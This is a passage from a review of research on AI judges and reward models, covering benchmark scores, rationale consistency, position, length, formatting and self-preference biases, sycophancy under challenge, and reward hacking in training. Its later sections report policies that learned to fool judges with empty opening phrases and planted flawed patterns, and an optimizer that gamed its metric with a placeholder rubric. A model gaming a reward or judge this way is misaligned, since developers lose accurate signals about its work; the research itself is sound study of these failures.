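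| Benchmark | Best in original paper | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 70.1% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench | 80.9% (o3-mini) | 82.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1% | 93.4%, split into pairs |

Published scores are often less comparable than they look. Wang and colleagues list their own judge at 82.0% on JudgeBench and the reward model GRAM-R² at 81.0%. But the 81.0% gives JudgeBench's four subjects equal weight, while the 82.0% weights them by the number of pairs. When weighted by pairs, GRAM-R² scores 84.9%, higher than the judge.

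The two RewardBench 2 scores measure performance on different tasks. Lai and colleagues split each set of four answers into three pairs, as does *RM-OPD* (2026). If a judge gets each pair right 93.4% of the time and its errors are independent, it picks the best of four answers 81.5% of the time (0.934³).

### A judge tuned on 15 examples

Developers who adjust a judge until it matches a small set of labels may be fitting only that set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rates software code from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, it matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it matched only 51.9% of the scores on the full set of 54.

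The judge matched 12 of the original 15 scores (80%) and 28 of the full set of 54 (52%). The full set includes the original 15, so the drop on new material was probably larger. If the judge still matched the same 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, but two other causes may contribute. One is the small sample, since even without tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%. The other is the source of the reference scores. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but the other 39 were scored by a language model that had been tuned to within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average, so most of the full test measures agreement with another AI.

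Rewriting the rubric did not improve agreement with human labels. Over four rounds of stricter definitions and new rules, agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%, never exceeding the original prompt's 46.3%. It rose to 51.9%, a gain of three directories, only when the judge had to write its rationale before its score instead of after it.

An earlier prototype came to agree more closely with human scores even though its own scores no longer depended on what it was judging. An automatic optimizer had replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. This made the judge's output unreadable to the scoring software, which recorded a 3 for everything. Because the human scores averaged close to 3, the typical error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the optimizer kept the change.

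### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A generative judge's rationale gives researchers something to check besides the verdict. Wang and colleagues compared judges' reasons with those of human experts, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which the experts explained their preferences. Their measure, rationale consistency, works as follows:

1. GPT-5 breaks each expert's explanation into separate, specific reasons and drops vague ones. The researchers keep comparisons with three to seven reasons.
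2. The judge lists its five most important reasons and gives a verdict.
3. Another language model matches the judge's reasons with the expert's and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can be used only once, so one broad remark cannot count as several.
4. The total is divided by the number of expert reasons.

In one comparison, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The expert lists four points, including that one answer never names the product and exceeds 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose the same answer as the expert. o3's reasons match three of the four points, for a score of 75%. o3-mini's reasons, which include the emoji and the clearly labelled options, match none of them and score zero.

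The best of 19 models reached only about 40%. Across the whole test, o3-mini chose the expert's answer about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", though the term usually refers to a model that hides its aims, and nothing in these results suggests intent.

A score of 40% does not mean that 60% of a judge's reasons are wrong, because sound reasons that the expert didn't mention get no credit, and a judge that gives five reasons cannot match all seven on an expert's list. The ranking of models is more trustworthy than the scores. It hardly changed when a different language model did the matching, and it was similar on a set of creative-writing comparisons with other annotators.

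Lai and colleagues measured more directly how often judges reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They used Gemini 3 Pro to combine the human reviews of each HelpSteer3 comparison into a reference rationale, and then to check whether the judge's rationale identified the same decisive points. The last column shows the share of right verdicts whose rationales failed this check.

| Judge | Right verdicts | Of these, wrong reasons |
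|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| RM-R1, 32B (Qwen version) | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM, 32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Although the judges' scores for verdicts differ by less than six points, their scores for reasons differ by a factor of ten. Gemini 3 Pro's score for reasons is probably inflated, because it wrote the reference rationales and checked the judges' reasons against them. The check may also reject sound reasons that differ from the reference, but GPT-5 and Claude passed it nearly nine times in ten, so it cannot be very idiosyncratic.

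#### Training on reasons

Training usually rewards deliberative reward models only for the verdict, which can make their reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge this way, its rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking evidence takes effort and adds little to the reward if a superficial cue usually leads to the same verdict.

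Their alternative multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so a wrong verdict earns nothing and a right one earns more when its reasons match the expert's. The score also depends on order. Suppose an expert gave four reasons and the judge's list matches three of them, in positions 1, 3 and 5. At each match, the method calculates the share of the list so far that has matched, then divides the sum by four:

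(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.57

If the same three matches came in positions 3, 4 and 5, the score would be 0.36, so the judge learns to put the important reasons first.

With this reward, rationale consistency rose to 37%. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% on JudgeBench and 87.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 75.7% and 84.9% for a judge rewarded only for its verdicts. The improvement in reasons carried over poorly to creative writing, where consistency rose from 23.9% to 25.3%. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge's verdicts stopped following from them.

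A policy trained with the new judge also did better on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, scoring 69.1% against 62.0% for a policy trained with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general requests, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. The method needs human explanations as well as labels, and explanations are scarcer.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

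Benchmark scores are good predictors of how well a reward model performs at best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests. The linear correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87. In counselling dialogues, *PRMB* (2026) found a weaker rank correlation of 0.63, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Best-of-n resembles the benchmark itself, since in both the reward model chooses among finished answers from models that do not change.

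In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a higher benchmark score did not always mean a better policy. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models, very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different model from the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts from those used to train the policy.

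Other studies also find a weak link between benchmark scores and results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, but they tested only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking matters more than its RewardBench score.

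Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored less than a point apart on each of three benchmarks. In separate training runs, each judged the answers of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B also gave wrong reasons for its judgments more often than any other judge.

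Across all the paper's judges, the correlation between verdict accuracy and the quality of the trained policy was 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. When a verdict counted only if its reasons were sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. But this contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Among the six other policies, whose scores the paper lists, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for verdicts alone and 0.81 to 0.92 for verdicts with sound reasons. Checking reasons still predicts policy quality better, but its main advantage may be detecting a judge that will fail badly.

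Verdict accuracy also counts all errors as equally harmful, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that they are not. In the paper's simplified model, training raises an answer's probability in proportion to the product of its current probability and the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the increase is proportional to 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 for the excellent one. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of −1 would prevent this.

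Other errors make little difference. A bad answer that scores too high, but still below the average, does not become more probable. Errors in scoring answers that the policy almost never writes don't matter much either.

Shang and colleagues then trained four small policies with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the standard of quality. They also tried a version of accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

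Because so much depends on the policy, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a benchmark's top reward model and apply it in their own setup, rather than simply use that model.

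## Systematic biases of AI judges

A bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as picking the longer answer whenever the judge is unsure. Taking more votes from the same judge does not remove it. A biased judge can also agree with human labels, because people may share the bias.

### Position

A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual test is to show the judge the same two answers in both orders and check whether it picks the same answer twice, as an unbiased judge would. A strongly biased judge picks whichever answer is in its preferred position both times.

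*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran this test on 1,120 pairs. Verdicts were inconsistent on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen3 model and 76% for the older Llama 3 8B. These rates overstate the bias because they include random changes of verdict. The direction of the inconsistent verdicts is better evidence of bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 inconsistent pairs of verdicts on a set of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on 142 pairs and favoured either position much less.

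In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found almost no position bias in five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge compared two identical answers and could declare a tie. Identical answers are easy to recognise as tied, so the test may miss bias between answers that differ but are equally good. Pan and colleagues report that position bias is strongest when answers are close in quality. This suggests that a slight preference for a slot, or for the letter that labels it, can decide the verdict when the judge has little evidence about quality.

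Scoring one answer at a time does not fully avoid order effects. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores or the criteria also affects the result. Averaging over several orders reduces this effect.

The standard remedy for position bias in pairwise comparisons is to judge each pair in both orders. Soumik kept a verdict only if it was the same in both orders and otherwise recorded a tie. The table shows agreement with human labels on MT-Bench and on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing.

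| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |

The rule helped on MT-Bench, where some human labels are ties, but hurt on LLMBar, where one answer is always better and so a tie always counts as an error. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders, as the Google study did, avoids this problem because the answer with the higher average probability still wins. Training can also make a judge more consistent, as it did for J1.

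### Length and formatting

Longer answers are often better, so a judge that prefers them is not necessarily biased. To separate length from quality, Soumik paired answers with versions nearly three times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. Soumik also paired complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges usually preferred the complete answer to the cut one, so they could recognize when extra length was useful. Their verdicts on the padded answers differed widely.

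A third set tested formatting by presenting the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type. Each score in the table is the share of verdicts favoring the longer or formatted answer minus the share favoring the other, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

| Judge | Padded over original | Markdown over plain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
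| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting had the larger effect on most of the judges, and people share little of this bias. In a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, though two annotators are too few for a precise estimate.

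People share AI judges' preference for longer answers, according to *AudioJudge* (2025), which tested models as judges of spoken answers. Every model favoured the longer answer in pairs that people had rated as ties, but this barely changed the ranking of the systems being judged because ties made up only about a fifth of the data. AI judges may have learned the preference from human labels, in which length often accompanies completeness and is therefore an easy cue.

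Longer answers still get better scores from the newest models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked one another's answers to doctors' questions. On average, an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.3 places higher out of eight. Some of the longer answers were probably more complete, so bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

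Efforts to remove length bias can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a longer correct one. The paper's correction to the reward reduced both errors. None of the prompting methods that Soumik tried reduced length bias in every judge. Having the judge reason before its verdict reduced formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik also recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them.

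### One pair with two biases

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer. The judge gives a bonus p to whichever answer comes first and a bonus ℓ to the longer one. Adding these to the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the judge picks the longer answer:

- when it comes first, 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ + p)))
- when it comes second, 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ − p)))

The quality scores cancel out because they are equal. The table uses ℓ = 0.8 and p = 0.4.

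| Correction | Longer answer first | Longer answer second | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 68% |
| Length bonus subtracted | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Judging the answers in both orders removes the position bias, but the longer answer still wins 68% of the time. Subtracting the length bonus without swapping the order still gives the first answer a 60% chance of winning. The judge is fair only with both corrections. Taking a hundred votes in a single order would make the longer answer almost certain to win.

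The tie rule makes a judge that favors longer answers look more reliable than it is. The judge is likely to prefer the longer answer in both orders, so its two verdicts will often agree.

Adding a second judge with the opposite length bonus, −0.8, would also bring the average to 50%, but adding one with the same bonus as the first would leave the average unchanged.

A developer can estimate position bias (p) by swapping the order of the answers, without knowing which is better. Length bias (ℓ) is harder to estimate because it requires human labels or pairs of answers whose quality is known, and labels from people who like long answers would hide part of the bias. *DIAL* (2026) estimates order effects separately, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the judges' verdicts closer to human preferences.

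### Deference to confident claims

Sycophancy in an assistant means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. A judge is also sycophantic if it abandons a sound verdict because someone objects. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models for this, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks included deciding whether a reply was unsafe and whether an AI had written a text.

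The researchers first repeated the question, added random characters to the prompt or reordered the arguments. These changes add no information, and they altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The researchers then challenged each verdict for ten turns. The table shows the share that changed.

| Challenge | Yes/no, one turn | Yes/no, ten turns | 1–5 scale, one turn | 1–5 scale, ten turns |
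|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14% | 27% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Appeal to an expert | 22% | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| False claim that reviewers disagree | 32% | 44% | 22% | 40% |
| Arguments by another model | 31% | 55% | 10% | 45% |

The 1–5 scale looks more stable partly because the study counted only score changes of two points or more. Stability under trivial changes was also a poor predictor of stability under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts in the control test but was the fourth easiest to persuade under sustained pressure.

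Where the correct label was known, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted challenges were from right to wrong, as were 70% of those under another model's arguments. The scripted challenges may have changed verdicts without regard to the truth, rather than steering judges towards error. If a judge is right 60% of the time and changes yes/no verdicts at random, 60% of its changes will be from right to wrong.

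Some changes may have been reasonable. *BASIL* (2025) points out that changing one's mind is not sycophancy when an objection contains real evidence. Disagreement from three real reviewers would be a good reason to reconsider, but these reviewers were invented. The Meta researchers also chose borderline cases, which raised the rates for scripted challenges by 5 to 13 points in the one dataset they checked.

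An answer's explanation can sway an AI judge even when nobody is trying to persuade it, as in ordinary policy training. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the explanation. An ordinary plausible explanation shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

Human preference data is a likely source of this deference, because raters often reward a model for agreeing with them. People also defer to authority and to automated systems, as *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) notes when discussing judges that can check claims with tools. However, the Meta study did not give people the same challenges, so it doesn't show whether they would hold out longer.

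The paper did not find a fix either, but it did find a way to predict which verdicts were more likely to change. The less the nine judges agreed on a case before any challenge, the more often their verdicts changed later, with an average correlation of 0.59. One judge's consistency when asked the same question repeatedly was a weaker predictor, at 0.42. A developer could send the cases that divide a panel to human raters.

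### Preference for their own answers

A strong model may often choose its own answers simply because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore separates legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is correct, from harmful self-preference, where it is wrong. Even harmful self-preference may not be favoritism, because a judge that could not solve a problem may also fail to recognize the right solution.

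Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this. They compared the judge's wrong answer with a better one, then replaced it with another model's wrong answer. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference:

Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Across 37,448 comparisons, mostly with models from 2024 or earlier, 89.6% of AI judges' apparent preference for their own answers also occurred with other models' answers. About half of the re-examined earlier findings remained statistically significant. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more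 than it gave other models' wrong answers.

#### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference bias on open-ended requests. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers recorded how often it chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by two other models.

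Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, with 19.3% against 42.2%, or −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero. Seven of the 20 struggled even with pairs of clearly unequal quality, so their scores mean little. The other 13 were better judges but not reliably fairer, as six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers and three were roughly neutral.

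The baseline is weaker than the paper suggests. When a judge compares answers from two other models, the choice of which answer to count is arbitrary, so the baseline reflects only how often the judge gives the same verdict after the answers are swapped. It can't correct for the judge's general preferences, so a model that prefers long answers and also writes them would appear to favour itself. The quality scores are also rough, since GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points.

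#### The same answer before different judges

Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer, so they didn't need equally good answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. They measured self-preference bias as the average rank an answer received from the other seven judges minus the rank it received from the model that wrote it.

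All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above its competitors' in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked its answers about second on average, so its bias of 0.97 places was close to the maximum possible. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30% of its competitors', but still ranked them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

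The results of Ansari and colleagues may differ from the mixed results of Yang and colleagues because the models were newer, the questions were medical or the method was different. Neither study can separate a model's preference for its own text from a consistent idea of what makes an answer good. For example, a model that values completeness will write complete answers and rank them highly, and it may be right to do so. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so we don't yet know which judges were closer to expert opinion.

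#### Causes and remedies

A judge's bias toward its own answers does not depend on knowing who wrote them. When Ansari and colleagues showed the models' names, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. Familiar style is a more likely cause. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges rated predictable text higher than people did. Human raters who have written none of the answers have no direct equivalent of this bias.

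Removing the rubric left the bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. The type of criterion may matter more. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found comparatively little bias on instruction-following criteria, which are easier to verify.

Yang and colleagues had the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. This reduced the bias of four models by 31.5% on average, though LongCat's fell by 69.9% and the other three improved much less. Reasoning before the verdict does not reliably reduce the bias. It sometimes increased the bias slightly in Yang and colleagues' tests, and Roytburg and colleagues also found inconsistent effects.

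### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on its outputs. To study this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models to imitate each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the trained copies against one another.

The leakage score measures how much higher a student's win rate is with its own teacher as judge than its average win rate across both students' teachers, as a percentage of that average. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. The table shows results for Mistral 7B students, with judges related in different ways to the models that wrote the training data.

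| Relation of the data's author to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These results come from comparisons between the GPT and Gemini families. The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage is common but not universal.

The judges could not reliably recognize their students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified the student who wrote each one 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up recognizable habits. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

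When the teachers supplied preference labels for direct preference optimization instead of answers to imitate, the score was only 5.2%. Labels therefore seem to pass on less of a judge's style than written answers do. Even so, a developer who uses the same model to label data and test the result still risks an inflated score.

People could likewise favour a model trained on answers they wrote, but the InstructGPT results showed little sign of this.

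Of the remedies Li and colleagues tested, estimating the judge's bias on separate examples and adjusting its verdicts worked best. On pairs with human labels, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related student than wrongly rejected it. The adjustment reduced this gap from 17.8 points to 7.3. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict reduced it only to 15.6, and changing the prompt did not help.

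### Panels of different judges

A panel of models from several developers can cancel biases that point in different directions, such as Llama's taste for padding and Claude's slight distaste for it. It cannot cancel a bias that all its members share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

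k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Human raters shared fewer errors and were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes by the same measure.

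*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result with ten open models, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Panels are better suited to reducing self-preference, which Kohli's task could not test because the judges had not written the sentences. In the rankings by Ansari and colleagues, averaging all eight judges gives the model that wrote an answer only one-eighth of the weight, so an average bias of 1.22 places moves the answer by about 0.15 places. Leaving that model off the panel removes this effect, but a closely related model may still favour the answer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, found signs of such favouritism among models based on Qwen.

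## What happens when a model is trained against an AI judge

A benchmark tests an AI judge on a fixed set of answers, but in training the policy's answers keep changing in whatever direction raises the reward. A judge that grades nearly every ordinary answer correctly may still accept some rare kind of worthless answer. This flaw barely lowers the judge's benchmark score, because almost none of the benchmark's answers are of that kind. In training, though, the policy gets a reward each time it happens to write one, which makes it more likely to write another.

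Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a flaw in an AI judge when a training run collapsed. The judge, a general-purpose model called Qwen2.5 72B, was comparing the policy's responses with reference answers. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving the problems and wrote only a short phrase that would normally introduce a solution, and the judge kept marking these phrases correct.

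The researchers then gave many judges ten empty responses like these, some of them just a punctuation mark. On questions from a range of subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted the empty responses 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5 72B 51%, and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time, though o1 accepted one phrase 11% of the time on another set of questions. Every judge had the correct answer in its prompt, so the errors were not due to a lack of subject knowledge.

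A judge's high accuracy on ordinary answers gives little protection against exploitation. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained the same starting policies against a judge and a fine-tuned version of it. The fine-tuned judge correctly judged 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original. On hard problems, policies learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three.

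Researchers had studied the general problem, called over-optimization, before AI judges became common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimized a policy against a small model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the large model's score roughly followed the curve

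d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the score has risen by 2.5 at d = 5 and is back where it started at d = 10. The curve describes how much quality a policy gains and then loses. It does not predict which flaw in the reward model the policy will find.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

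Lyu and colleagues can often predict this before training starts. A flawed pattern of answer becomes more common only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the expected number of rewarded answers per training step the pattern's exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of answers the policy writes per step, p is the share of them that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern.

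Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. It uses pattern A in 2% of them, and the judge accepts A 60% of the time, so A is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. It uses pattern B in only 0.5% of them, and the judge accepts B 90% of the time, so B is rewarded about 1.2 times per step. We would expect the policy to exploit A first, because it produces A often enough to be rewarded for it more, even though B would look more worrying in a test of the judge alone.

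To test the idea, the researchers trained a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) on mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked whether each answer was correct, but its results did not affect training. The researchers also measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 flawed patterns across 471 problems.

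Only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled responses contained one of these patterns unprompted, too few for any pattern to become common in a run of 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the answers with each pattern. They prepared three starting policies and rotated the rates, so that every pattern was rare in one policy and fairly common in another. This let them vary how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it.

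Each test measured the share of the policy's answers that followed a given pattern, were wrong and still passed the judge. A pattern counted as exploited if this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table compares exposure with simpler predictors. Its last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher on the predictor than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. This column covers the 24 runs with the four main judges.

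| Predictor | Named the first exploited pattern | Separated exploited from unexploited patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate predicts well which patterns are dangerous, but poorly which of those comes first. The last row is below 0.5 because the more accurate judges were exploited slightly more often. With only four judges, that is probably a coincidence of which models the researchers chose, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that a more accurate judge is automatically safer.

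In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. To test exposure directly against simpler predictors, the researchers did six further runs, each starting from a policy with only two planted patterns. They chose the patterns so that exposure and a simpler predictor gave different answers about which would be exploited first. They recorded their predictions before training, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

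Exposure also predicts when exploitation becomes visible. In the main runs, a pattern had usually earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became established in these runs. In the example above, only A would pass that level.

Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first, because it describes the starting policy. A pattern with a higher false-positive rate can still replace it later. In four of the two-pattern runs, the policy first exploited the more common pattern, while the other had the higher false-positive rate. In three of those four, the second pattern had replaced the first by the end of training. Once most answers in a GRPO group use pattern A, which the judge accepts 60% of the time, an answer that uses pattern B, which it accepts 90% of the time, has an expected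 reward well above the group's average.

#### Why hard prompts matter

Exploitation in this study happened only on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. Seven pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty showed exploitation on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, which the original policy solved five to seven times in eight.

GRPO's scaling explains much of the difference. If a worthless answer is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, its adjusted score is +2.65. If the judge also accepts five correct answers, that score falls to +0.58. In the experiments, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. Each accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on the policy when the problem was hard than when it was easy.

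A rejected exploit also has a cost, which depends on how well the policy does by answering honestly. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, the average effect of writing a flawed pattern is proportional to

(FPR − q) / √(q × (1 − q))

For pattern A, with a false-positive rate of 60%, this is about +0.96 on hard problems (q = 0.21) and −0.08 on easy ones (q = 0.64), where the policy does slightly better by trying to solve the problem. A version of exposure that includes this term separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better, at 0.993.

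This is awkward for developers who, like Shopee, remove easy prompts to give the policy more to learn from. The evidence on difficulty is weakened, however, because the hard and easy problems also differed in their mix of sources.

The study covers only one small policy, one kind of mathematics problem and 14 known patterns, which the researchers had to plant. A KL penalty might have slowed the drift, but the training did not use one. Larger policies may also find patterns that nobody has listed.

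### Planted biases in open-ended tasks

Most people would recognize a bare punctuation mark as a failed answer. The biases of judges on open-ended tasks are harder to see, because a flattering or overconfident answer may also be a good one, and nobody has an answer key. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against a rubric and a second judge checks only for a chosen feature, such as praise of the answer's own quality. The reward is

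clean score + 0.5 × b

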